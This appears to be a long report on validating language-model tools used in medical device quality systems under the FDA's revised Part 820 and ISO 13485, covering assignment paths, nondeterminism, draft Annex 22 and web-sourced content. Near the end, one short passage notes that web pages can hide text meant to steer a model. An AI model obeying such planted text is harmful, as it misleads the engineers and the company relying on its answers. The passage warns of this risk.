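# Decision-support-only AI tools in regulated medical device work and the requirement for human review

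## Software tools, quality systems and the two meanings of decision support

Medical device manufacturers must follow detailed rules on how they design, make and monitor their products. Many now use AI tools for part of this work, such as finding regulations, drafting procedures, checking technical files and assessing complaints. A company may class such a tool as decision-support-only, meaning that its output is advice and a qualified person must check it before it enters a regulated decision or record. AI that is itself a medical device falls under different rules.

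An engineer at a company that makes infusion pumps might ask a chatbot whether changing the plastic in a tubing connector requires a new regulatory submission. In the United States, the question arises because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The FDA generally requires a follow-on submission when a device changes, unless the change follows a plan the agency has already authorised. For many moderate-risk devices, this submission is a new 510(k), a notification which argues that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For a high-risk device, it is usually a supplement to the premarket approval (PMA).

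"Generally" doesn't settle the question, because the right answer depends on the pump's class, its history and the likely effect of the new plastic, and the engineer may have typed in only some of this. If the chatbot mistakenly answers "no" and nobody checks, the company could sell a pump that lacks a required review. A mistaken "yes" is safer but wastes time and money. Either way, the company needs to know what status the chatbot has under its own quality rules.

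### The quality management system and its rule on software

A manufacturer's quality management system (QMS) is the set of documented processes it uses to design, make and monitor its devices and to show that they comply with the law. Much of it is procedures, forms and records. For example, a procedure for approving design changes will require a person to record why a new connector does or does not need a regulatory submission.

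The international standard for these systems is ISO 13485, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first issued in 1996. Many regulators already relied on it while the FDA kept a separate regulation, Part 820 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, so companies selling both in the United States and abroad had to meet two similar sets of requirements. *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) ended most of this duplication. The rule, which took effect on 2 February 2026, removed most of the old Part 820 and incorporated the 2016 edition of ISO 13485 by reference. Section 820.10(a) now requires manufacturers to document a QMS that complies with the applicable requirements of the standard. A device made in violation of Part 820 is legally "adulterated", which exposes the device and the people responsible to regulatory action.

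The FDA adopted the text of ISO 13485 but still handles enforcement itself. In its answers to common questions about the *Quality Management System Regulation*, the agency says that it will not require ISO 13485 certificates and that holding one does not exempt a company from inspection. A future edition of the standard would enter US law only if the FDA amended the regulation. The agency also says that inspectors may now read internal audit reports, supplier audit reports and management reviews, which the old regulation kept from them. An inspector can therefore ask to see internal audit reports that a manufacturer wrote with a chatbot.

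Subclause 4.1.6 of the standard requires the manufacturer to have documented procedures for validating the software it uses in the QMS. Validation means documented evidence that the software is fit for its intended use. The manufacturer must validate the software before first use and "as appropriate, after changes to such software or its application" (quoted in Rose, 2018, *Understanding QMS Software Validation Requirements in ISO 13485:2016*). The effort must be proportionate to the risk of using the software, and the manufacturer must keep records of the validation.

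The last three words of that quotation mean that a company has to consider validation again when the application of its software changes, even if the software itself does not. This would happen, for example, if a company had validated a chatbot for tidying the English in its procedures and an engineer started asking it about regulatory submissions.

The requirement applies to many parts of the business. *Quality Management Systems for Drugs and Devices*, a text from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs, lists design and development, testing, labelling, corrective action and complaint handling among the uses covered. ISO's *Medical device software* (2017) is a companion report that helps manufacturers choose validation activities. The FDA's non-binding advice, *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), explicitly includes artificial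 intelligence and machine learning tools. It recommends scaling the effort to process risk, which is the potential for a software failure to compromise production or the quality management system.

Email and accounting programs generally fall outside the requirement because companies use them for general business. The FDA looks at a program's intended use, and someone who asks a chatbot about a submission in order to complete a design-change record is using it for QMS work. For devices with a PMA, introducing the chatbot may itself need to be reported to the FDA, since a change to QMS software can count as a change to the manufacturing method. The agency recommends a 30-day notice if the change may lead to a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. Otherwise, a line in a periodic report may be enough.

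### What goes into a chatbot's answer

Validation checks whether software does what the company intends, so it helps to know how the chatbot answers the engineer's question. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. The model takes in a stretch of text (the prompt), computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Unless someone supplies the regulation, the model has no copy of it, and the answer reflects patterns in the training text. Much of the writing about Part 820 predates February 2026. Section 820.30 held the US requirements on design control for decades and is now empty. An answer that refers the engineer to that section would be out of date, even if it read well.

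Developers deal with this by putting more text into the prompt. One method is retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the question. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, describes a retrieval system that checks device documents against requirements. The software extracts the text, cuts it into chunks of 1,400 characters and converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers used to compare text by meaning. For each requirement, it finds the six best-matching chunks among one device's documents and places them in the prompt. The model then writes a label such as "Satisfied" or "Not satisfied", a short reason and some quotations, and a separate step checks that the quotations occur in the source. The model therefore works from a few pages of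 what may be a very long file, and it has to answer without the relevant passage if the search misses it.

Web search does much the same with pages from the internet. The manufacturer does not control the version, source or approval of these pages, although ISO 13485 requires it to control the external documents its QMS depends on. A page's text may change from one day to the next, or the page may describe another country's rules.

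The application also has a persistent memory. It stores notes from the engineer's earlier sessions, for example that the engineer works on a moderate-risk pump, and inserts them into later prompts. This saves the engineer some typing, but it also means that two colleagues can type the same question and send the model different prompts without noticing. The model receives the question, the retrieved passages, the web pages and the stored notes as one input. The application can label where each part came from, but a label does not guarantee that the model will give the regulation in force more weight than an old note or a stray web page.

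The same prompt may not produce the same answer each time. Suzuki sent 70 prompts, built from public FDA documents on blood glucose meters, to seven commercial models, each through two access routes, and ran each prompt five times on each of two days. Twelve of the fourteen combinations of model and route changed the label on at least one prompt. One prompt tested the requirement that a study include at least two meters and ten measurements per glucose level on each. In five runs on the same day, one model returned "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times.

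Another model gave stable labels within each day but changed one or two of them overnight, under the same version name. A manufacturer that tested it only on the first day would have judged the labels stable. A rule that calls for validation after changes is hard to apply here, because the customer cannot see the hardware and software that a commercial model runs on. Such variation is not inevitable, since Suzuki's own system returned exactly the same output each time when the hardware and settings were held fixed. The study measured only whether answers repeated, so it does not show which were right.

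### Decision support for clinicians

A manufacturer faced with a tool like this may well decide to call it "decision support". The trouble is that the phrase already has a meaning in US device law. There it refers to software that helps doctors, nurses and other health care professionals decide about patients, for example by warning that two drugs interact. In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress took some of this software out of the legal definition of a device. The test is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and the FDA interprets it in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). A software function has to meet all four of these criteria:

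- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test instruments, or patterns and signals from equipment such as an electrocardiograph.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, about a patient or of a general kind such as clinical guidelines. A single blood glucose result qualifies. The FDA treats the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, which rules the function out.
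- It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. Software that advises patients or their carers does not qualify.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, the intent being that they will not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

The criterion on independent review is the most relevant to a device manufacturer with a chatbot. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe in plain language the product's purpose, required inputs, method, underlying data and performance in clinical studies. The output should also flag gaps, such as missing or corrupted data. In the agency's view, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of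 the advice.

The rules for software that gives a single answer are less settled. The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that gave one specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) reports that the FDA has removed this language, and calls the revision significant "but also a bit confusing". The agency still holds that software giving a specific directive does not meet the criteria for non-device software. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

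### Decision support inside the manufacturer

The engineer's chatbot advises on a rule and a company record, and no patient's treatment depends directly on its answer. Tools like this are not normally medical devices. *Large language models in healthcare quality management* (Knott, Krebs and Kerscher, 2026) concludes that in Europe, quality management tools are devices only if they serve a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. It adds that the validation requirement in subclause 4.1.6 applies whether or not the software is a device. The review concerns hospitals more than manufacturers, but the point applies to both.

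Mixing up the two meanings is risky. Clinical software that meets the four criteria is not regulated as a device for that function. An internal tool that meets them must still be validated, because the validation requirement depends on the tool's use in the QMS, not on whether it is a device. The scope statement in BSI's edition of *Medical device software* likewise covers any software that automates part of a quality system and excludes software that is itself a device. A company could sensibly borrow the idea of independent review, for instance by making sure that its regulatory specialist can open the passage behind each answer, but it could not cite section 520(o) as a reason to skip validation.

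The term "decision-support-only" appears to have no official standing as a name for internal tools. Part 820 does not define such a class. Subclause 4.1.6 refers to software used in the QMS and the risk of using it, but has no separate category for software that only advises. The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems by risk, and Knott and colleagues expect most quality management applications to fall into the limited-risk or minimal-risk classes.

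In August 2026, the FDA asked for public comment on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), one axis of the proposed framework runs from information that does not direct the user, to information that directs an action, to supervised action, and then to fully autonomous action. A company could place its chatbot on that axis, but the paper covers medical devices, which are a different kind of product, and it is neither draft nor final guidance.

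Researchers have described the same arrangement without making it a formal class. In Suzuki's account, the model's output is a preliminary assessment that a qualified expert checks against the source, and only the expert's decision enters the quality record. *Vibe Medicine* (2026) covers AI agents that can draft 510(k) and QMS documents, and describes their output as "structured drafts" that qualified people must review before submission. Both accounts give the authority to a person, but neither supplies a definition that a manufacturer could cite to an auditor.

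So a company assigns the label to its own tools, and the company's procedures determine what it means. At one manufacturer it might mean that a named regulatory specialist reads the regulation behind every answer and writes down the reasons for the decision. At another it might mean a line at the bottom of the chat window warning that AI can make mistakes. Subclause 4.1.6 applies to both tools, and an inspector who sees the label will have to read the procedure to find out which kind of tool it describes.

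## How a tool is assigned to the advisory or the validated path

A manufacturer that uses the label "decision-support-only" needs a way to decide which tools get it. The choice is between two sets of controls. On the advisory path, a qualified person reviews each output before anyone acts on it, and most of the protection comes from that review. On the validated path, the company tests the tool for a defined intended use, and staff may then rely on the output within that use. No regulation names these paths, but a company can build a procedure for choosing between them by asking five questions in order:

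1. What is the intended use?
2. Is the tool part of the QMS?
3. What happens if it fails?
4. Does a qualified person check every output?
5. Does the tool read uncontrolled content, keep persistent memory or give free-form interpretations?

The company added the question about the three properties. The other questions follow the FDA's reasoning in its guidance on software assurance. The order of the questions matters because a company that begins with "a person will check it" may never work out what happens when that person misses something.

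The agency issued the current guidance on 3 February 2026, the day after the new Part 820 took effect. An earlier final version appeared in September 2025, three years after the draft. Craven (2025), in *FDA finalizes device production and quality system software guidance*, lists the mention of AI and machine learning tools among that version's updates. The agency kept its own definitions, though commenters wanted it to follow the international guideline on quality risk management more closely. None of the worked examples in the guidance involves a language model, so applying it to a chatbot requires some interpretation.

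### Intended use and the boundary of the QMS

The FDA recommends assessing each function of a program separately, because one product can serve several purposes. In its example, if staff use a spreadsheet only to record the time and temperature of a curing process, the company may just need to assess the vendor and install the software correctly. If someone adds a formula that calculates statistics to monitor the process, the company might have to validate that formula.

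A chatbot needs a specific intended use even more than other tools do, because its text box accepts any request. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) gives two examples from medicines manufacturing. One tool retrieves and summarises closed reports of deviations (departures from an approved procedure) so that a person can investigate a new deviation. The other determines the probable root cause from the same reports. The model and the records may be identical, but the company needs very different evidence for each tool. "Regulatory chatbot" is therefore too vague to serve as an intended use, while "suggests passages of US regulations for a specialist to read when assessing a design change" is specific enough to test.

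Next, the manufacturer decides whether that use is part of the QMS. The FDA distinguishes direct use from supporting use. Software is used directly if it automates a QMS process, collects or processes QMS data, or maintains a quality record. Supporting uses include testing other QMS software and automating general record-keeping that is not part of the quality record. The manufacturer must validate both kinds of software, though supporting software often carries less risk and so needs less validation work.

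A chatbot that advises an engineer isn't necessarily supporting software in the FDA's sense, even though it "supports" a decision in the everyday sense. On a plain reading, a tool that drafts complaint assessments is processing QMS data, which is direct use even if a person rewrites every line.

Some tools fall outside the QMS, so the validation requirement does not apply to them. In one FDA example, a developer uses a debugger while writing a system for corrective and preventive actions (CAPA) and removes all the debugger content before the system goes live. The debugger never becomes part of the QMS, although the FDA still recommends a light check that it works. The example is weak support for excluding a chatbot, because the chatbot's answer may remain in a design-change record as the stated reason for the change, whereas nothing from the debugger remains in the finished system. The FDA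 recommends that manufacturers document how they decided whether a tool is part of the QMS, so a company that excludes a chatbot because it is gone once the work is done should at least record that reasoning.

### What happens if the tool fails

The FDA considers a function to pose a high process risk if its failure may cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. The manufacturer has to consider all reasonably foreseeable failures, even unlikely ones such as a power cut. With a language model, a confident wrong answer is clearly foreseeable.

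The agency's examples of high-risk software functions include controlling a temperature essential to device safety, producing instructions that patients need, and deciding, with little or no human review, whether product is acceptable. Software that routes CAPA tasks, logs complaints or manages procedures generally poses less risk. The agency accepts that risk is a spectrum and lets companies use labels such as "moderate", but in its recommendations it treats everything below high as "not high".

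Two restocking examples show how a human check can change a tool's risk rating. Both involve an enterprise resource planning system, which is software for managing things like a company's orders and stock. In the first, the software orders materials and has them delivered to production, and a qualified person checks them before use. If a mix-up brings the wrong materials, that person should reject them, so the manufacturer rates the risk as intermediate. In the second, the software also does the checking and no qualified person looks first, so the wrong materials could end up in a device. The manufacturer rates this as high risk and scales its assurance work to the harm that the device could cause.

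This pair is probably the best support in the guidance for an advisory path, but the check in the example is easy. The person has the material in hand, knows what it should be and can refuse it before it does any harm. An engineer who reads a fluent answer about 510(k) submissions can't check it as directly without opening the regulation.

Another example in the guidance is a reason not to rely on the label, because it shows that a final human decision does not protect against a missing output. The example concerns software for managing nonconformances, which are failures to meet a requirement. If the affected product has already left the manufacturer's control, the software prompts the user to decide whether the product needs a correction or removal. Although the user makes the decision, the manufacturer in the example rates this function as high risk and tests it with a detailed script,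 because a necessary removal might never start if the prompt failed to appear.

The agency also describes a reporting tool that does not pose a high risk, but adds that this tool is "not intended to inform quality decisions". Most advisory tools exist to inform such decisions, so a company could not assume that the same rating applies to its chatbot.

Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, propose a stricter order for AI agents in drug development. The company first rates the risk as if there were no controls, then works out how much risk remains with them in place. Human review counts as a control, which the company has to validate as part of the workflow. The rating also depends on what an agent's tools, credentials and network connections would allow if a control failed, not just on what the procedure permits. A chatbot described as advisory would therefore be rated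 as able to edit complaint records if its login allowed it to.

In the restocking examples, by contrast, the rating already includes the person's check. Both methods may lead to the same controls, but a company that uses the VITAL order also learns how exposed it is if reviewers stop checking. A company that follows the FDA's order should at least record that its rating depends on the check. VITAL is new, and Burugupalli and colleagues say future work should assess whether different assessors get the same results with it.

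### Assurance activities and records

The rating determines how much work the company does. For high-risk functions, the FDA suggests considering scripted testing, in which the tester follows recorded test cases, or a mix of scripted and unscripted tests. For other functions, unscripted testing may be enough. The tester might run through realistic sequences of use (scenario testing), look for failures they expect from experience (error guessing), or work toward a goal with pass/fail criteria but no step-by-step instructions (exploratory testing). The agency doesn't tie the methods rigidly to risk levels, and an unscripted test may sometimes suit a high-risk function better.

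In the training-records system example, testers try to bypass the process flow and delete the audit trail. Someone testing a regulatory chatbot might similarly ask about section 820.30, which is now empty, or describe a design change without giving the device's class.

A company can also rely on other safeguards, such as the vendor's own validation work, monitoring that would reveal faults, and later steps that fully verify the output. The agency says these can reduce how much additional assurance work is needed. In an example about online software, the vendor documents every automatic update to the functions that matter, along with its test results, and the manufacturer assesses how the update affects the intended use. A company that rents access to a commercial language model should find out whether its vendor will provide the same documentation.

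The record should state the intended use, the result of the risk analysis, the tests, any issues and a conclusion on whether the software is acceptable. It should also name the person who did the work and give the date, with a further review and approval where appropriate. The record can be short, and the FDA's sample would fit on about a page. In that sample, a manufacturer tests a spreadsheet that graphs nonconformance data. The tester creates, reads, updates and deletes an analysis, and finds that typing text into a number field causes an error. The manufacturer adds a rule that allows only numbers, and the test then passes.

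The help menu of a data-analysis program is at the bottom of the scale and needs only an assessment of the vendor and the system, and proper installation. The manufacturer still records the intended use, the risk analysis, the conclusion, and who made the assessment and when.

### Whether full verification removes the need to validate

If a qualified person checks everything a tool produces, a company might reasonably ask why it should validate the tool at all. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device manufacturers, accepts part of this argument in an article on validating ChatGPT and similar systems. It concedes that subclause 4.1.6 of ISO 13485 contains no exception for verified output, but infers one on these grounds:

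- The very similar requirements for validating processes do not apply if later monitoring or measurement verifies the output.
- The FDA took the same view in section 820.75(a) of its regulation.
- The standard allows a risk-based approach, so validation is unnecessary where there is no risk.

The analogy with processes is reasonable, but the standard has an exception for processes and none for QMS software, which may mean its drafters did not want one for software. Section 820.75 was also part of the old Part 820 and disappeared in February 2026. The argument from risk is harder to dismiss, but effort can be greatly reduced without being eliminated, and the FDA takes this approach. Supporting software needs less work but still needs validation, and full verification reduces the additional effort. The agency offers no exemption for QMS software whose output somebody checks.

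The practical gap between the two paths may be small for low-risk tools. The Johner Institute tells companies to keep an inventory of their AI tools that lists each one's purpose, processes, risks and need for validation. A company that does this and adds a reasoned conclusion, a name and a date has most of what the FDA recommends for something like the help menu. If the company sells in the United States, it is safer to file this as a validation record.

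The Institute would exempt the drafting of standard operating procedures from validation, because people have to review and approve them anyway. It would also exempt most software code, provided the usual reviews and tests follow. But it lists "determining regulatory requirements" among the uses that need validation, along with writing test plans and evaluating clinical literature and customer feedback.

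A specialist can review a list of requirements just as a manager reviews a procedure, but the Institute treats the two differently. It explains that language models invent or ignore requirements in a way that people generally don't, and that a gap in a test plan is harder to find than an error in a design document. It reports that clinical evaluations citing invented literature have already reached notified bodies, the organisations that assess devices in the EU before sale. The choice of path therefore depends on whether the review would reveal the error. A reviewer can see a badly worded step in a procedure, but would have to repeat the search to find a requirement missing from a list.

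On that test, the exemption for procedures seems too broad. A complaint-handling procedure normally contains legal deadlines for reporting serious incidents, so a chatbot that drafts it is also determining regulatory requirements. If the reviewer corrects the wording but assumes the deadlines are right, nobody has fully verified the draft.

The Institute warns that its exemptions assume people really check. It expects that people will check rarely used tools more carefully than tools in routine use, where good past results make staff less inclined to look closely. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without checking it enough. To counter it, the Institute suggests training and requiring concrete review results.

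An advisory label does not exempt a company from validation. Part 820 requires validation whatever the company calls the tool, and even the Johner exception depends on someone verifying the output, which a label cannot guarantee. If a reviewer does check the output, the label can change what the company has to show, with less evidence needed about the tool's accuracy and more about the reviewer's ability to catch its errors.

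### The three properties

The assignment also depends on how the tool works. Uncontrolled content can change after the test, persistent memory can alter the input without anyone noticing, and a free-form interpretation has no fixed answer to score against. Any one of these properties is a reason to keep a tool on the advisory path, because it makes good test results weaker evidence of later performance.

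A company adopts this presumption for itself, and not everyone would share it. The Johner Institute rejects the claim that language models cannot be validated. It argues that people are not perfectly consistent or correct either, so where people currently do the task, a company should measure how well they do it and hold the tool to that standard. But it also says that risks are harder to assess for a tool that accepts any prompt than for one that accepts only structured data, and it wants the prompts, reference documents, model and settings under version control. To meet these conditions, a company may well remove the properties, for example by replacing the open web with an approved library, switching off the memory and limiting the answers to fixed labels.

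These properties, together with the earlier answers, determine which path a tool takes. A QMS tool with none of the properties can go on the validated path once its tests support that. A tool with any of them goes on the advisory path if a qualified person checks every output and has the means to find the errors. If a tool has any of the properties and some of its output goes unchecked, it can't go on either path, and the company has to change the tool, change the process around it, or stop using the tool for that purpose.

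### Draft Annex 22 for medicines

European medicines regulators have proposed guidance that gives much more weight to the type of model. The draft *Annex 22* comes from the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of medicines inspectorates. It would add to the guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the quality rules for making medicines. The annex is written for medicines, so a device manufacturer can use it only as a comparison.

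The draft covers models that are static, meaning they do not learn during use, and deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. This excludes generative AI and large language models, which the draft says companies should not use in applications with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity ("critical applications"). Companies may use such models in other applications, but qualified and trained staff must always be responsible for ensuring that the outputs suit the intended use.

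The FDA instead starts from the consequences of failure and does not rule out any type of software. The contrast is clearest for a system like Suzuki's, which uses a language model but returns identical output on fixed hardware and settings. The draft excludes language models as a group because their output may vary, so it excludes this system even though that reason does not apply to it.

Clauses 3.3 and 10.5 of the PIC/S draft deal with companies that test a model less because a person makes the decision. Under clause 3.3, the description of the intended use should include that person's responsibility, and the company should monitor the person's training and consistency as it would for any manual process. Under clause 10.5, the company should keep records of the process and may have to review or test every output. In Drapeau's view, a company with less assurance about the model needs more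 assurance about the person.

A case in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* shows why reviewing every output may not be enough. Sachin Bhandari, the consultant who wrote the article, advised a medicines manufacturer that used an AI tool to classify deviations by risk. The quality team approved each classification, and each looked reasonable. When the company compared several months of results by site, it found that the tool had never classified a deviation at one packaging site as high risk, although some should have been. The model had learned from a site that made sterile products, and it scored events low when familiar words such as "sterile" were absent. A company that relies on human review should therefore look at trends as well as single outputs.

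The draft annex may still change. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose inspectors' group is drafting it, has been revising the text since the public consultation, which ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025. According to minutes of a February meeting (EMA, 2026), the consultation drew about 1,300 comments and a final document was expected by the end of the year. The group's chair, Brendan Cuddy, told O'Connell (2026), in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, that the drafters were considering a move away from the distinction between deterministic and probabilistic models. They might instead look at a model's impact on product quality and patient safety, and at how a company can reduce the risks. That would bring the annex closer to the FDA's approach.

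The agency held a workshop on this question on 30 June and 1 July 2026, with a day of expert presentations followed by a closed session for the drafters. The event page, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, lists the questions for the experts. One was how much human oversight a company still needs when it has guardrails (technical limits on what a model can do). Another was whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

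EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of the fourth quarter of 2026 for giving the European Commission a final text of the annex. On 4 November, Pharmaceutical Online still described the annex as a consultation draft. For now, the published position excludes generative AI from critical uses.

### One model in four configurations

Suppose that the infusion pump manufacturer runs a language model on its own server and sets it up in four ways.

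| Configuration | Input | Output | Human check | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | Staff requests | Emails and invitations for trade fairs | The sender reads the text | Outside the QMS |
| Regulatory assistant | Open web pages and stored notes | Open answers about design changes | A specialist reads the regulation and decides | Advisory path |
| Technical file checker | Approved documents only, with no memory | A fixed label, quotations and a short reason | An expert checks every item until testing is complete | Validated path after testing |
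| Complaint sorter | Complaint records only, with no memory | "Escalate" or "routine" | A person reads only the escalated complaints | Validated path, with rigorous testing before use |

The intended use determines how the office assistant is assigned, because trade fair emails are general business. The company writes this down and tells staff what the intended use covers. If someone pastes in a complaint and asks for an assessment, that is a new use, and the company has to go through the questions again.

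The regulatory assistant is in direct use, since its answers feed into design-change records. If it wrongly says that a new plastic needs no submission, the plastic could react with a drug once the pump is on sale. The tool also has all three properties. It can go on the advisory path only if the specialist can find its errors, including rules it omits. The specialist therefore starts from the company's controlled list of regulations and uses the tool's answer as a second check. The Johner Institute would want validation for a tool that determines regulatory requirements. Limiting the tool to suggesting passages weakens this objection, but only while staff respect the limit. The company still documents the intended use, the risk analysis and some error-guessing tests.

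The technical file checker resembles Suzuki's system, which also processed infusion pump documents. Suzuki ran 516 combinations of device and requirement four times, in different orders and on different days, and the results matched at every stage. The outputs changed on a different model of graphics processor, so the manufacturer has to include the hardware in its change control. To show that the labels are correct as well as repeatable, the manufacturer has experts label a set of test cases and decides in advance how many errors it will accept. It validates the labels and quotations but treats the short reason given with each label as advice, because the reason is free text. Suzuki would still leave the decision on every item to an expert.

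The complaint sorter has none of the three properties. Nobody reads the complaints it marks as routine, although it may look like decision support because a person handles everything it escalates. If it wrongly marks a report of a pump delivering too much of a drug as routine, the company may never investigate. This is the same kind of failure as the missing prompt in the FDA's nonconformance example, and the company should rate it as high risk.

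For a tool of this kind, the Johner Institute suggests having several people label several hundred pieces of customer feedback, and having one person label them more than once. The company can then measure sensitivity, which is the share of critical complaints that the tool catches, and see whether it drops for certain languages or for longer messages. If the tool catches fewer critical complaints than staff do now, the company can have a qualified person read every complaint and use the labels only to decide which to read first. The tool would then be on the advisory path, and a wrong label would only delay the review of a complaint.

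## Tools that read uncontrolled content

The regulatory assistant is the only one of the infusion pump manufacturer's four configurations that reads the open web. It can use far more material than the company could file, including rules published the same morning. But ISO 13485 requires a company to control the documents its staff work from, and a web search bypasses those controls.

### What document control requires

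The Johner Institute's *Document Control* describes document control as a documented procedure for how a company creates, reviews, approves, labels, distributes and updates documents. The requirement is in subclause 4.2.4 of ISO 13485, which has been binding in the United States since February 2026. According to MedDeviceGuide, an information site for the industry, the procedure has to ensure that:

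- authorised staff review and approve each document before the company issues it
- staff review documents periodically and update them
- readers can see the current revision and what has changed
- people have the relevant version wherever they need it
- documents stay legible and easy to identify
- the company identifies external documents and controls their distribution
- nobody uses an obsolete document by mistake, and any that the company keeps carry a label.

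According to isoTracker's *Medical Devices Document Control Requirements*, the item on external documents covers those that the company has determined it needs to plan and operate its QMS. The company therefore has some choice over which documents are covered, but it could hardly leave out the regulation that determines whether a new plastic in a tubing connector needs a submission.

A manufacturer cannot control what the FDA publishes, but it can control the copies its staff use. The FDA's *MDSAP QMS Document Control*, a procedure for an audit programme that several countries share, defines a controlled copy as "a formal copy of the latest, approved version of a document". Someone has to track, update and store that copy. For an external regulation, a specialist might download the text, confirm that it is in force, record the version and date, and withdraw the copy when a new version replaces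 it.

When a chatbot searches the web, nobody at the company has approved the source or fixed the version, and usually nobody keeps a copy. If an inspector asks a year later which text supported a design decision, the company may have only a link, and the page may have changed. Engineers can still read web pages, but problems arise when a regulated decision depends on a page that nobody has checked or kept.

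### Two versions of one guidance document

Official sites have this problem too. The FDA issued *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software* on 24 September 2025 and replaced it just over four months later with a version that adds "Management" to the title. The September version cites section 820.70(i) of the old Part 820 as the source of the duty to validate software. The new regulation removed that section, so the replacement cites subclauses 4.1.6, 7.5.6 and 7.6 of ISO 13485 instead. Much of the other wording is identical in the two versions.

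The two versions are easy to confuse because their web pages show the same docket number and the documents share the number GUI00017045. The FDA states on the current version's page that it supersedes the September version. The September version's page had no such notice, and on 15 March 2026, almost six weeks after the replacement, the FDA still listed that version there as "Final". A reader who started on that page would have had no reason to look for a newer document.

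Other pages on the FDA's site were out of date. On 11 February 2026, the FDA's *Production and Process Controls (P&PC)*, part of a guide for inspectors, still referred to about twenty sections of the old Part 820 and carried no withdrawal notice. On 29 April, the FDA's *Medical Device Premarket Approval and Postmarket Inspections* still directed inspectors to an inspection guide and a compliance programme that the FDA says it stopped using on 2 February.

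The official Code of Federal Regulations (2013) includes section 820.70 because it was the law at the time. Manufacturers may still need that text, since the FDA says its investigators may review records from before the change. But a program that extracts one paragraph from the 2013 edition may leave out the year, which a person who opens the edition can see.

### One question, from search to answer

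Suppose in the spring of 2026 the engineer asks the regulatory assistant which rule requires the company to validate its complaint-handling software. The right answer is subclause 4.1.6 of ISO 13485.

The assistant's model first turns the question into search terms. Because most of its training text on the subject predates February 2026, those terms may well include "820.70(i)", a section that has since been removed, and the search will then mostly find pages about that section. The right text is also harder to reach, because the FDA refers manufacturers to a read-only copy of ISO 13485 on a portal run by the American National Standards Institute. An ordinary search is more likely to return a summary of subclause 4.1.6 than the subclause itself.

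Some of these summaries are wrong. In May 2026, rapath's *Production & Process Controls*, an unofficial page, presented sections 820.70 to 820.86 as the current regulation. It also placed software validation in section 820.70(h), which covered manufacturing materials, instead of 820.70(i). Accurate summaries can also go out of date, as Craven's report on the September guidance did.

The search engine then ranks the pages. Ranking methods differ, but they generally estimate how relevant and useful a page is, not whether its contents are in force. Favouring government sites is sensible for most regulatory questions but would not help here, because many of the outdated pages are on those sites. Comparing passages by meaning would not help much either. The sentence stating the validation requirement is almost the same in both versions of the guidance, apart from the rule it cites, so the two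 passages would probably get very similar scores.

Next, the application extracts text from the highest-ranked pages and passes some of it to the model. This step can separate a passage from the notice that explains its status. The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) now opens with a note that it predates the new regulation, which manufacturers should review. A few pages later, the text still cites section 820.70(i) as the reason companies must validate QMS software. An extract from that page would not include the note. The FDA's September 2025 guidance mentioned the coming change only in a footnote.

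A draft can also be mistaken for a final document. The FDA's 2022 draft guidance on software assurance uses phrases such as "when final", but a passage without them could easily read like settled advice. Version labels are not always reliable either. The 2024 revision of the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) audit manual, which the FDA hosts, has version .009 on its cover and .008 at the foot of a later page. According to MedDeviceGuide's *MDSAP Audit Preparation Guide*, the manual's replacement came out on 2 February 2026 with a revision date of 6 February.

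The manual also shows how an answer can cite the wrong country's law. It lists the relevant Australian, Brazilian, Japanese and US provisions one after another under its first audit task. If the application cuts the list in the wrong place, the model may receive a Brazilian article number without the Brazilian regulator's name.

Finally, the model writes the answer. It may misread a correct passage, since models sometimes distort or overgeneralise legal material they are given, as *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) explains. It may also cite a source that does not exist. In this example, though, the most likely mistake is an answer that names section 820.70(i) and links to a real FDA page marked "Final". An engineer who checked only that the source was real and official would accept it.

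That mistake would do little harm, because the company has to validate the software under either rule. The same mistake would matter more if the engineer asked whether an FDA inspector can read the company's internal audit reports, because the new regulation reversed the answer.

Web pages can also contain text written to steer a model, sometimes hidden from human visitors. The model may treat this text as an instruction because it receives the page and the question together.

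### How often citations are wrong

No study here measured error rates on US device regulations, so the closest evidence comes from other areas of law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) contains 1,670 test items built from the decisions of three Thai courts. For each section of law that a court cited, it includes the text in force on the day of the decision and the text in force on 1 September 2026. Three language models graded the answers from 0 to 10, using the scheme Thai bar examiners use.

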